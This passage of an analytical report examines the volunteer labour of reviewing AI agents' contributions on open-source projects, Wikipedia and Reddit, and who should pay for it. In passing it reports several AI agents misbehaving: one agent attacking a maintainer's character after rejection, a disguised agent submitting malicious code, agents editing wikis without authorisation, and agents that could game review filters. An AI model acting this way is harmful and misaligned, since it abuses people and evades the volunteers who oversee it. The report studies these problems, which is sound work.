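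In the same post, Stenberg described curl's key maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink of what we can muster." The project decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from 26 October. More than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so this opened most of the work to outside helpers. Stenberg hoped more people would share the work, though he did not expect each report to take less of it. In the model, this raises volunteer hours and leaves arrivals unchanged. The drawback is that attackers can read about a minor flaw slightly earlier, before users have a fix.

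The largest delivery came soon afterwards, on 5 November, when Anthropic sent curl a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities (44 low severity and one medium) and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a curl maintainer had signed the project up for Anthropic's free scanning service. At the September 2025 rate, 45 reports would have taken about three months to arrive. Stenberg accepted that the team had asked for this, and thought other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

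Large deliveries like this are cheap to produce. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours. The volunteers in the model, who have 20 hours a week in total, would need about 89 weeks.

Reporters can reduce the burden by doing part of the remaining work. The security company Aisle used AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 vulnerabilities that the project later published, more than any other group or individual. Its staff checked the findings and wrote several dozen changes to the code themselves. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg has only praise for the arrangement.

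It is hard to predict how long the surge in reports will last. The flaws were already in the code, so each fix leaves one fewer to find. Stenberg writes in his slides that newer findings tend to be less serious and that the surge will probably slow down eventually. But he also writes that curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and that AI tools will keep trying them. He did not expect relief within the next several months.

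Most of these reports were useful. Handling them is a different job from catching misbehaving agents, but the same few people do both. Curl also had a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests that autumn, and working on real but minor flaws leaves these people less time to check those requests for malicious code. An attacker could take advantage of the overload, as the people behind Jia Tan did at XZ Utils.

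### Volunteers who leave or refuse

Volunteers can cut their hours whenever they like, and unpleasant work gives them a reason to. Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, worries mostly about maintainers who deal with false reports alone. The analyst firm RedMonk quotes him as saying that someone who doesn't know such reports are common may lose a lot of time on one. He thinks the surest way to burn volunteers out is to waste their time on work they don't love, for no result.

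AI can also take away the part of reviewing that volunteers enjoyed. Afroz and colleagues read a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source. One mentor had liked reviewing first attempts because the mistakes showed that somebody was learning, but wrote that now "it feels like we are doing free work for robots". Another said that a newcomer's patch used to show what had confused them, and that AI hides those gaps. Explaining a mistake to an agent also doesn't train a future colleague who could share the work.

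Burnout was common among maintainers before agents arrived, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Stormy's Corner's *is ai killing open source software* reports that 60% of maintainers have considered quitting and 44% cite burnout. Neither figure measures how many left or how many blamed AI.

Some groups have paused work or closed. On the mentors' list, one person wrote that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout. Jazzband, the Python collective, shut down. These cases show that AI-generated work can contribute to a decision to stop, but not how often it does.

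Volunteers have also withdrawn together in protest. Stack Exchange, which runs question-and-answer sites including Stack Overflow, depends on unpaid moderators. At the end of May 2023, the company told them to stop removing most posts they suspected of being AI-generated, arguing that moderators were wrongly accusing too many people.

On 5 June, many moderators and other volunteers went on strike. They stopped closing unsuitable questions and handling reports of bad posts, and the volunteers who ran an anti-spam bot switched it off. The strike lasted about two months, until the company and the moderators agreed on what kinds of evidence would justify removing a post.

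The strikers objected that the company expected them to keep its sites in good order while taking away a power they considered necessary. They did not ask for pay or shorter hours. The company's worry was also reasonable, given how often people misjudge AI writing. The dispute shows that a community can lose much of its reviewing capacity even when its volunteers have plenty of time, and that organised moderators can force a negotiation, unlike a lone maintainer who stops answering messages.

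### Time that AI gives back

AI also saves maintainers time. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey estimated that it cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average. Zorz reports that those who used it also estimated that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. Three in four maintainers used AI to help check submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Curl's maintainers have added AI code analysers and review bots. The AI-assisted reports they receive now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce.

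If a half-hour review really took 40% less time, it would take 18 minutes, and the model project could review about 67 items a week instead of 40. The 45 items arriving each week, which had caused an ever-growing backlog, would then wait about eight hours on average.

These savings are people's own estimates, and about one in five respondents said that AI made the most complex tasks take longer. The savings also seem to conflict with reports of longer reviews from 64% of maintainers on large projects. Both could be right, because a tool might cut 40% from the time needed for a review that would otherwise have taken twice as long as before.

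Contributors get faster as well. Suppose they spend as many hours as before but need 52% less time for each change. They would then submit about 62 items a week instead of 30, and the new capacity is 67. The average time to a decision would rise from 0.7 days to 1.7, even though everyone was working faster. This calculation assumes that a person spends time on every contribution, but someone who leaves an agent running may spend almost none.

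## How communities limit what reaches their reviewers

Since faster reviewing may not be enough, communities also try to limit what reaches their reviewers. Curl did this by ending its bug bounty. Others have written rules about AI, restricted who may contribute, or used software to sort contributions before a person reads them.

### Rules about AI

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies for contributors in 118. Of these policies, 51% welcomed AI-assisted work, 27% permitted it without encouraging it, and 22% discouraged or banned it. About half (51%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a person to take part, usually by reading and understanding the code before submitting it.

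A larger study published a few months later, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), covered 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% allowed AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. The first study counted policies that discouraged AI together with outright bans, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show that projects had become more tolerant.

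A disclosure rule takes an honest contributor very little effort to follow and helps reviewers see where to look more carefully. Projects disagree about the form of the disclosure. The Python interpreter RustPython asks for a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", which many coding agents add automatically, so contributors have to remove that label. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts "Co-Authored-By".

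Contributors can also ignore the rule. Few contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample of slop disclosed their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which disclosure was more common in projects that had adopted explicit AI policies, so the rules may influence people who read them.

Rules that require a responsible human let contributors use an agent but not leave it unattended. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans "agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval", according to Treude and Baltes. Maintainers can check compliance by asking questions about the code, though an agent may answer well enough to pass.

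Some projects also require contributors to write their own messages. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies prohibited using AI to communicate with maintainers, while 13.9% explicitly allowed it. A ban spares volunteers from long generated replies, but it probably excludes some capable programmers who rely on AI to write in English.

A complete ban on AI use is the simplest rule to state, but it turns away people who use AI competently and may still let through work from people who hide their use of it. Some projects address the agent directly. The contribution guide of DSPy, a library for building AI software, includes the line "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs." This stops only agents that read the file and obey it.

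A project can also have no special rules for AI. Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects by their main approach: prohibiting AI, allowing it within limits and holding a person accountable, or applying the project's usual quality standards to everyone. With the last approach, maintainers don't have to work out who wrote the code, but they still have to look at all of it.

### Wikipedia's rules for bots and for AI text

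English Wikipedia regulates automated editing and AI-written text separately. The May 2024 version of its bot policy requires anyone who wants to run an automated editing program to get approval for each task. The applicant describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors support it. Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group then usually allow a short trial, during which the applicant must check the bot's edits and repair any mistakes.

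An approved bot has its own account, which identifies the person responsible for it. The bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot immediately.

AI agents do not fit this process well, because the group approves defined tasks and an agent may choose its own. The policy also generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, so an agent with permission to improve any article would be unlikely to qualify.

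The policy is also hard to enforce against an agent that looks like an ordinary editor. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how that agent edited at a human pace and volume, unlike the fast bots editors were used to. Some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" still covered it, while others pointed out that an agent can cause concern without editing quickly or often.

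Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content. It dates from 20 March 2026, eight days after TomWikiAssist wrote about its block. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that administrators had been receiving more and more complaints about AI, and quotes a description of editors as "being overwhelmed". Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use machine translation for articles from other language editions. The rule is a guideline, though news reports call it a policy, so editors should generally follow it but may depart from it in exceptional cases.

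The two rules cover different cases. Someone who pastes a chatbot's article into Wikipedia by hand breaks the guideline but not the bot policy. An unapproved agent breaks the bot policy even if it writes no prose and only updates population figures.

Both rules give volunteers a clear reason to undo an edit or block an account, but they do not prevent the edit from appearing. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents edited wikis without authorisation, although Wikipedia's approval process for bots had existed for years.

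### Limits on who may contribute

GitHub now lets a project cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, with exceptions for contributors it trusts. Kilo Code, a coding tool, sets its own limit by asking contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time.

A cap works best against a few very active accounts. Most of the accounts in Raskin and colleagues' sample had opened only one slop request each, so a cap would not have affected them. A deployer can also divide the work among several accounts to avoid the cap.

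According to Treude and Baltes, the project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Reviewers therefore don't have to read code submitted by a stranger's agent.

However, the endorsement applies to an account, and its owner may later hand the work to an agent. Patient attackers like Jia Tan could also earn it. Requiring an endorsement is most likely to shut out newcomers who have a good fix but know nobody in the project.

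Ghostty also keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work, and blocks their future contributions. Other projects may consult the list, which could save many maintainers from discovering the same careless contributor separately. It could also spread a mistaken accusation to projects that have never dealt with the person. A deployer on the list can get around it by opening a new account.

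Other projects accept no code from outsiders. The drawing library tldraw began automatically closing outsiders' pull requests in January 2026. The web browser project Ladybird takes changes only from its maintainers, and OpenAI accepts no outside code for its Codex agent, saying that Codex makes the programming fairly easy. GitHub added a setting that turns off pull requests.

Disabling outside pull requests protects reviewers' time more reliably than any other measure here, but the work may move to other channels, such as issues. PocketBase, a small database system, temporarily disabled outside pull requests because of AI spam and invited people to open an issue with a link to their own modified copy, which an agent can also do. Only 31.3% of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied gave any guidance on AI in issues, bug reports and security reports.

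Restrictions on outsiders also don't apply to people who already have write access. Yang and colleagues describe how a member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, submitted a 19,000-line change written with Claude Code. More than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. Reviewing a change that large takes a lot of work even when the reviewers know and trust its author.

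Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment software project jPOS, suggested that outside contributors submit the prompt they would give an agent instead of code. Maintainers would improve the prompt and generate the code themselves under controlled conditions. They would no longer have to trust a stranger's code, but they would have to pay for the computing and still check the result. Treude and Baltes found no project that had tried this.

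Projects in Treude and Baltes' review most often reported responding by closing or restricting access. However, the documents they read included no measurements of whether this or any alternative improved reviewing.

### Software that predicts effort

Maintainers can leave contributions open to everyone and use software to decide what deserves attention first. Dao and colleagues built a model for this from 33,707 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories. They added up the reviews and comments on each request and classed roughly the top 20% as high-effort. The model predicts which requests will fall into that group from information available at submission, such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types, and the length of the description.

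Reviewers who looked at only the 20% of requests that the model ranked highest would find 69% of the high-effort ones. For example, if 1,000 requests arrived and 200 of them were high-effort, reviewers who looked at the top 200 would find 138 of those and miss 62. A random selection of 200 requests would include about 40.

Maintainers could then ask for a smaller change, or reject the request, before a long exchange begins. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging agent requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly rejecting complex ones that lack a plan, and closing those that stall for 14 days. They acknowledge that this could penalise large but necessary rewrites, and propose exceptions for requests linked to an existing issue.

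Much of the model's success comes from recognising large changes. When the researchers tested it on later requests, it ranked a high-effort request above one that was not about 96% of the time, compared with 93% for ranking by size alone. In repositories left out of its training data, the model's score fell to 83% and that of size alone to 65%. A project that installs such a model without training it on the project's own history should therefore expect weaker results.

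The model predicts effort, which is a poor guide to harm. If a maintainer merged a request containing malware within seconds and nobody commented, Dao and colleagues' scoring would class the request as easy. A small malicious change might also rank low, and a project that approved low-ranked requests quickly would scrutinize it less than before.

A deployer could also learn to satisfy the filter. The researchers detected a plan by searching the description for terms such as "plan:" or "steps:", which an agent can easily add to any description. When they read some of the requests the model had missed, they found small, safe-looking changes that stalled because the agent could not deal with a reviewer's subjective feedback.

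### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads the code and comments on it before or alongside a human reviewer. GitHub released one, Copilot Reviewer, as a public preview in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines what happened when maintainers began using it.

From March 2024 to February 2026, the study followed 2,591 maintainers of projects written mainly in Python, of whom 689 started to receive Copilot reviews and 1,902 did not. Because maintainers adopted the tool in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each new adopter's work with the change among maintainers who had not yet adopted it. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between maintainers and of trends that affected everyone.

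After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Together these imply roughly a quarter more comments in total. The effects differed between requests from ordinary user accounts and requests from accounts that GitHub classes as bots:

| Change associated with Copilot Reviewer | User accounts | Bot accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed by each maintainer | +8% | +5% |
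| Lines added per request | −14.1% | +3.8% |
| Files changed per request | −33.8% | no clear change |
| Rate of merging, compared with requests Copilot did not review | +4.2% | −21.5% |

The averages don't show how requests changed over time. Requests from user accounts jumped in the first month, returned to their earlier level, and eventually fell below those of the comparison group, while requests from bots rose steadily. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors were enthusiastic about quick feedback at first but later wrote less themselves and automated more.

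This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. Maintainers may have started using Copilot because they expected a busy month, which would also produce an initial jump. In a second analysis, based on how heavily each maintainer used Copilot, the estimated rise in user-account requests was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in bot requests was stronger.

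The slower merging of bot requests is also ambiguous, because the requests in the comparison group, which had no Copilot review, came from all kinds of accounts. Maintainers may take longer over bots' work whether or not Copilot has commented on it.

The study has little evidence about AI agents. Most of its bots followed fixed rules, such as updating a dependency when a new version appeared. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of all pull requests. An agent running from an ordinary user account would count as a person in its data.

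Even so, the findings give reason to doubt that an AI reviewer will shorten the queue. It may speed up some decisions but attract enough extra work to leave the maintainer busier. It doesn't exclude anyone directly, but contributors who want to talk with a person may lose interest. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which projects that adopted simpler review bots merged more requests but had less discussion between maintainers and contributors.

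### Filters and human checks on Reddit

Reddit's moderators can use AutoModerator, a tool that applies rules they write. One rule might hold every post from an account less than a week old until a moderator approves it. This catches accounts newly created to post spam, but not an agent using an older account. It also delays genuine newcomers and people who open a new account to ask about something private.

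Reddit also runs its own filters across the whole site. These caught most of the Zurich experiment's AI accounts, which r/changemyview's moderators had missed.

In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for accounts that openly run automated software, and checks for accounts whose behaviour suggests that no person is behind them. A check might involve unlocking a device with a fingerprint. This would stop an agent that has no person to help it, and make it more expensive to run hundreds of accounts.

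A human check confirms that a person was present at that moment, not that the person writes the posts. The Zurich researchers read every AI comment before it appeared, so one of them could easily have passed a check. Some real people will fail the check because they lack a suitable device, and others will leave because they value their anonymity.

### What earns a reviewer's time

Rahman and colleagues also asked the 239 practitioners in their survey what they require before reviewing a change they believe AI wrote. The most common condition was that the change pass automated tests (66.5%), followed by a clear description of its purpose (56.9%). Evidence that a known person would maintain the code was a condition for 41.8%. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the change, and 13.4% said they now left AI-written changes until last.

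When asked what would make them postpone or skip such a change, 64.9% of respondents chose a vague, generic description. About half chose a very large request that the contributor had not split into sensible parts, and the same share chose missing tests for a change in behaviour. Few favoured automatically closing suspected AI-assisted requests from newcomers, and 80.8% preferred some form of special handling.

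These conditions help maintainers avoid careless submissions, but agents can easily meet the two most common ones by writing a clear description and running the tests before submitting. Finding a known person who will maintain the code for years is much harder, and it is also the condition first-time contributors are least able to meet.

Disclosing AI use also puts contributors at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed automated tests. For a change that reorganises code without altering what it does, 52.3% said they would probably accept a human-written version and 19.7% an AI-written one. The figures were 85.4% and 66.9% for documentation, and 8.4% and 5.4% for security-sensitive code.

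The real difference may be smaller. The question about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned further human explanation, so respondents may have answered it more strictly. These answers are also self-reports.

Some reviewers have also become less willing to teach. One wrote that they had "stopped writing long educational comments" on requests that looked like unedited AI output. This reviewer still helped genuine newcomers, but first asked them to show that they understood the change. This is a reasonable way to ration time, though a nervous beginner may look much like someone who has pasted in an AI's answer.

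### How these limits affect oversight

Rules and penalties fall most heavily on agents that are easy to identify. Suppose 100 agents try to contribute to a project that bans them, and 60 carry a label. Maintainers reject all 60 and recognise a quarter of the other 40, so 30 get through. If the deployers of 20 labelled agents then remove the label, maintainers will reject the 40 that are still labelled and recognise 15 of the 60 that are not, so 45 will get through without any warning to reviewers. These numbers are invented, but the low rate of disclosure among slop requests suggests that hiding is common.

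The known cases fit this pattern. Volunteers could quite easily apply a rule about bots to MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist, which did little to hide that they were bots, but not to the disguised agent at myNetwork.

Projects can give contributors less reason to hide their use of AI. The maintainers of Deno, another system for running JavaScript, require contributors to disclose AI tools but promise not to penalize them for using them. Such a promise would need to cover how reviewers treat the work, since contributors who expect labelled changes to be reviewed last still have a reason to remove the label.

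Wikipedia's approval process gives deployers a reason to come forward, because approved bots may edit. In exchange, volunteers learn who runs the bot, what it is supposed to do and how it behaves in a trial, which is much more than maintainers usually know about a stranger's agent. However, the process takes volunteers' time and covers only deployers who are willing to apply.

When a project closes to outsiders, its reviewers can't learn about the agents it keeps out. If myNetwork had turned off pull requests, the malicious code could not have arrived that way, and the project would have been better off. But Demir would have had nothing to examine, and the agent could have tried another project where nobody looked as carefully. It is reasonable for one project to close, but if many do, agents may concentrate on the projects still open, which may have fewer reviewers.

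Automatically closing pull requests saves maintainers nearly as much time as turning them off and preserves far more evidence, though that evidence is useful only if someone eventually examines it. The code in a closed request and the account that sent it usually remain visible on GitHub, so a researcher or another volunteer can look at them later, whereas a project that turns pull requests off has no request to examine.

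Closing a project to outside work also affects who will be available to review in future. Treude and Baltes cite research in which project owners used newcomers' visible activity to decide whom to trust with write access. Such a project will have to find new maintainers another way, or its existing reviewers will have nobody to share the reviewing with.

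## What the unpaid work is worth, and who gains from it

No matter how a community limits contributions, volunteers still have to spend time on the ones that get through. They aren't paid for that time, so its value can only be estimated. There are two main ways to do this.

### Two ways to value an hour

Replacement cost is what it would cost to hire someone to do the same work. It equals the volunteers' hours multiplied by the going wage.

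Opportunity cost is what the volunteer gives up. A programmer who moderates a forum when she could be earning $100 an hour from a client gives up $100 an hour, even if the forum could hire a moderator for $20. A retired programmer with no paid work to turn down gives up only free time.

Opportunity cost also depends on whether the volunteer enjoys the work. Suppose a maintainer values a free hour at $30 and gets $25 worth of enjoyment from helping a newcomer. That hour costs him $5. If he gets only $5 worth of enjoyment from correcting an agent's code, the hour costs him $25. The replacement cost is the same in both cases, so it misses the loss felt by the mentors who complained of working for robots. But replacement cost is much easier to calculate, because to measure opportunity cost, researchers would have to ask each volunteer what else they would do with the time.

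### The estimate for Reddit's moderators

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) calculates a replacement cost for Reddit's moderators. It uses moderator logs, which are private records of actions such as removing a post or banning a user, from 126 forums. 84 of the forums already published their logs through a bot, and moderators of the other 42 agreed to share theirs. The logs contained more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people.

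A log records when a moderator finished each action, but not when they started, so the researchers measured how long each action took by the gap since the previous one. If a moderator removed two posts 20 seconds apart, the second removal counted as 20 seconds of work. If the gap was longer than 60 seconds, the researchers assumed the moderator had taken a break and used that person's median time for the same type of action instead.

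The median moderator worked ten seconds a day. The busiest 10% did 68% of the work, each spending 3 to 40 minutes a day.

To estimate moderation time across the whole site, the researchers built a statistical model from 378 active moderators. It predicted a moderator's hours from public information, such as how busy the forum was and how often the person posted comments marked as coming from a moderator. Applied to all 21,522 active moderators, the model gave a total of 466 hours a day in 2020. A check with a different method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours.

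To estimate the wage, they looked up moderators who advertised on UpWork, a freelance marketplace. The median rate among the 31 in the United States was $20 an hour.

466 hours × 365 days × $20 = $3.4 million a year

This was 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. At the median rate for moderators in the Philippines ($6), the total would be $1.0 million.

More recent evidence on wages is mixed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also uses $20 an hour for moderation in English. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 11 of the 19 American content moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, or about $46 an hour given the hours they worked. That wage would raise the Reddit estimate to $7.8 million, but the sample was small and many of the moderators worked directly for large technology companies.

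The estimate of hours is a larger source of error, and Li and colleagues present their total as a minimum. The logs don't include messages to members, moderators' discussions on other sites, or time spent programming bots. The study also excludes private forums.

The 60-second limit would make work on suspected AI posts especially hard to measure. A moderator might spend five minutes comparing an answer with the account's earlier posts before removing it, but the method would count only that moderator's usual removal time. If the moderator decided the answer was genuine and did nothing, the work would not appear in the log at all.

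The data also predate ChatGPT, so they include no work on today's AI agents. No better estimate seems to have replaced this one, and *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements between moderators, still cites the $3.4 million.

A column in the Deccan Herald put the value at $3 billion, almost 900 times as much. It multiplied the 60,000 daily active moderators that Reddit reported for December 2023 by an assumed salary of $50,000. Most of the difference arises because the column counts every moderator as a full-time worker, whereas the average in Li and colleagues' estimate is about eight hours a year. People who moderate every day probably work much more than eight hours a year, but few can be doing it full time. If the 60,000 averaged 20 minutes a day, their work would be worth $146 million a year at $20 an hour.

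### A rough cost for agents' pull requests

Nobody appears to have published a similar total for the oversight of AI agents, but a worked example can show which missing facts matter most.

In March 2026, agents opened about 17 million pull requests on GitHub. Suppose that 1% of them reached unpaid reviewers, who spent ten minutes on each, and that an hour of their time was worth $30:

17 million × 1% × 10 minutes = about 28,300 hours a month

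28,300 hours × $30 = about $850,000 a month

With September's 110 million pull requests, the same assumptions give about 183,000 hours and $5.5 million a month. The table starts from the September figure and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Low value | Monthly cost | High value | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reaching unpaid reviewers | 1% | 0.1% | $550,000 | 5% | $27.5 million |
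| Minutes on each | 10 | 2 | $1.1 million | 30 | $16.5 million |
| Value of an hour | $30 | $15 | $2.75 million | $60 | $11 million |
| All three together | | | $55,000 | | $165 million |

The highest total is 3,000 times the lowest, so the $5.5 million is only an illustration.

The share of pull requests that reaches unpaid reviewers matters most. On the rough estimate given earlier, about 18.5% of agents' pull requests are public. Duma and colleagues found that a person took part in 16% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories. If the same is true of all public ones, people take part in about 3% of the total. Some of those people were paid or were checking their own agents' work, so 1% is plausible for unpaid reviewers. But Agarwal and colleagues found that reviewing habits can change within months.

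The ten-minute figure is an average across very different cases. Practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that the effort they put into a change depended on whether it was limited in scope, had a reason that made sense for the project, and had been tested beyond the automatic checks.

The example also leaves out security reports, forums and encyclopedias. At $30 an hour, the 280 hours of work a week implied by curl's busiest days would cost $8,400 for that project alone.

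GitHub could replace much of this guesswork. It could count the agent pull requests that come from people without write access to a public project, and how many of those were viewed by someone other than the deployer. It could then estimate reviewing time from the gaps between a reviewer's actions, as Li and colleagues did. Researchers would still have to ask maintainers which of those hours an employer paid for. On Reddit, moderators could share their logs again and mark the removals that involved suspected AI.

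### Costs that the hours leave out

Shambaugh's decision to close MJ Rathbun's pull request would be worth a few dollars at any of these wages. The agent responded by publicly attacking his character. Volunteers faced abuse from people long before this, and *AppealMod* (2023) cites research on moderators who were harassed by angry members and distressed by the material they had to read.

The work can be stressful even when everyone is polite. Gilbert describes keeping forums human as "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun". *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) examines the volunteers who run a Bangladeshi Facebook group for people who want to study abroad. Much of their strain came from checking facts and settling disagreements when somebody's future might depend on the answer. A maintainer who must decide whether a security report is real has a similar responsibility, which an activity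 log would not show.

Some of the burden falls on people other than the volunteers who do the oversight. In the queue model described earlier, going from 30 items a week to 38 adds four hours of reviewing, or $120 at $30 an hour. But contributors also wait five times as long on average, including newcomers who wrote every line themselves. If a newcomer gives up, the project may lose years of future help. An estimate of volunteers' hours also leaves out the harm to people whom moderators wrongly ban as bots.

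### Who gains from the work

The people and companies that use the software or read the site are the largest group of beneficiaries. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. That estimate covers all the work behind open source, and checking agents is a small part of it. But replacement cost leaves out the damage a check prevents, which can be large. Andres Freund exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils with a few hours of work that would have cost little to buy.

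Reddit earns money from the communities that volunteers moderate. It reported revenue of $2.20 billion for 2025, including $2.06 billion from advertising (Reddit, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*, puts Reddit's revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 at about $3.09 billion and its profit for the last of those quarters at $283 million.

Another $140 million of Reddit's 2025 revenue came mainly from data licensing, according to PPC Land. Data licensing lets other companies use Reddit's posts, for example to train AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that contracts Reddit signed in January 2024 were worth $203 million over about two to three years. Google's licence brings in $60 million a year, according to a Reuters report cited by 404 Media. At the end of 2025, Reddit still expected $143.7 million from its long-term contracts, most of them for content.

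Reddit acknowledges how much it relies on volunteers. In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, submitted to California, Reddit states that moderators do most community moderation without the company's involvement. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, warns that its business could suffer if it fails to keep enough moderators.

It is much harder to estimate how much of Reddit's revenue moderators bring in. The $3.4 million estimate is about 0.1% of Reddit's latest annual revenue of $3.09 billion, but it is based on hours worked in 2020, when Reddit was a far smaller business. Moderators also account for only part of that revenue, since users write the posts and employees run the site and sell the advertising. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily work out how much advertising revenue comes from removing one harmful post.

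Moderators' work against AI posts is clearly connected to what Reddit sells. Reddit (2026) told investors that people want "real human perspective" as synthetic content floods the internet. Moderators help Reddit provide that perspective by removing AI answers.

AI developers benefit from the same work, because they train models on text from Reddit and Wikipedia. They can also learn about faults in their models without paying a tester. For example, any developer could study what Shambaugh published about MJ Rathbun. But this helps a developer only if it sees the evidence and can connect it to its own model. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it learned anything from the DseWiki moderator's work.

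Deployers get a free expert opinion on their agent's work. If a maintainer merges the change, the deployer also gets public credit and no longer has to maintain it. This last benefit may be shrinking. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and his team has made 60 to 80 improvements to the game engine Godot for its own use. When he offered Godot one small fix and disclosed that he had used AI, the project rejected it under its AI rules. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) that his team keeps such fixes in its own copy because AI has made a separate copy easy to maintain.

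### What volunteers receive

Maintainers can gain a lot from AI contributions. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm involve AI. The AI fixes he saw were mostly wrong at first, but over the past year they have become roughly right. Users who would once have sent a complaint for him to deal with in his spare time now send a possible solution. Zorz reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

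Whether reviewing agents' contributions saves a maintainer time depends on what share of them are useful. Suppose each contribution takes ten minutes to review, and a useful one saves an hour of programming. The maintainer breaks even if one in six is useful. But a contribution saves that hour only if the maintainer would otherwise have done the work. A new feature that nobody on the project had planned to write saves no time, although users may be glad of it.

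Some maintainers also receive free AI tools. GitHub has for years offered its Copilot assistant free to people who maintain popular projects, and curl received its scan from Anthropic at no charge. A tool's price is a poor measure of its value to a maintainer. A subscription that normally costs $20 a month is equivalent to 40 minutes of work at $30 an hour. If it saves the maintainer five hours a month, it is worth $150. But a tool that mainly finds more problems to assess adds to the maintainer's work, even if it makes the software safer. De Icaza pays for his own tools. He runs two AI reviews before he reads a contribution closely, and they often find flaws that would take him hours to trace.

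Reddit's moderators have received less from the company's growth. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Reddit invited moderators and other users to buy shares and set aside about 1% of its common stock to fund community programmes. Moderators who bought shares could profit if the price rose, but they had to risk their own money.

Many volunteers want something other than money. Li and colleagues note that moderators value their independence and the chance to shape a community, and some maintainers in Tidelift's survey did not want to be paid. Agents can make these rewards harder to enjoy while offering little in return, especially outside software. A maintainer may get a working bug fix from an agent, but AskHistorians exists to provide answers from human experts, so its moderators gain almost nothing from reading an AI-generated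 answer.

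## Whether developers, deployers or platforms should bear the cost

When a volunteer spends an hour on a stranger's agent and gets nothing useful from it, economists call the lost hour an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several principles for deciding who should bear such costs, but these don't always lead to the same answer.

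### Four ways to choose who pays

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that people should face the costs they impose on others, for example through a tax. Someone who has to pay for the harm an activity causes will go ahead only if it is still worthwhile.

Suppose a deployer spends 50 cents on each pull request an agent writes, and maintainers merge 2% of them. A merged request is worth $50 to the deployer's reputation and $100 to the project, and reviewing any request takes $5 of a volunteer's time. On average, the deployer gets $1 of value for each 50-cent request, so it has a reason to continue. The project gets $2 of value per request but uses $5 of volunteer time. Charging the deployer $3 per request, the project's average loss, would make it stop.

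If maintainers merged 20% of the requests instead, the project would gain an average of $20 per request submitted, for the same $5 of reviewing. Pigou's reasoning would then not justify a charge. It supports charging for work that wastes reviewers' time rather than for agents' work in general, but a maintainer usually has to read a request to tell whether it does.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose an agent writes ten changes, only one of them is good, and volunteers need ten minutes to review each one. If the deployer sends all ten, the volunteers spend 100 minutes. A deployer who knows what the agent was supposed to do might need only five minutes to check each change. If the deployer checks all ten and sends only the good one, the deployer spends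 50 minutes and the volunteers spend ten, for a total of 60.

A third principle is that whoever benefits should pay, which is how towns often fund flood defences. This can raise money even when nobody can find the deployer. However, it does not discourage anyone from deploying careless agents, and each beneficiary can hope that the others will pay.

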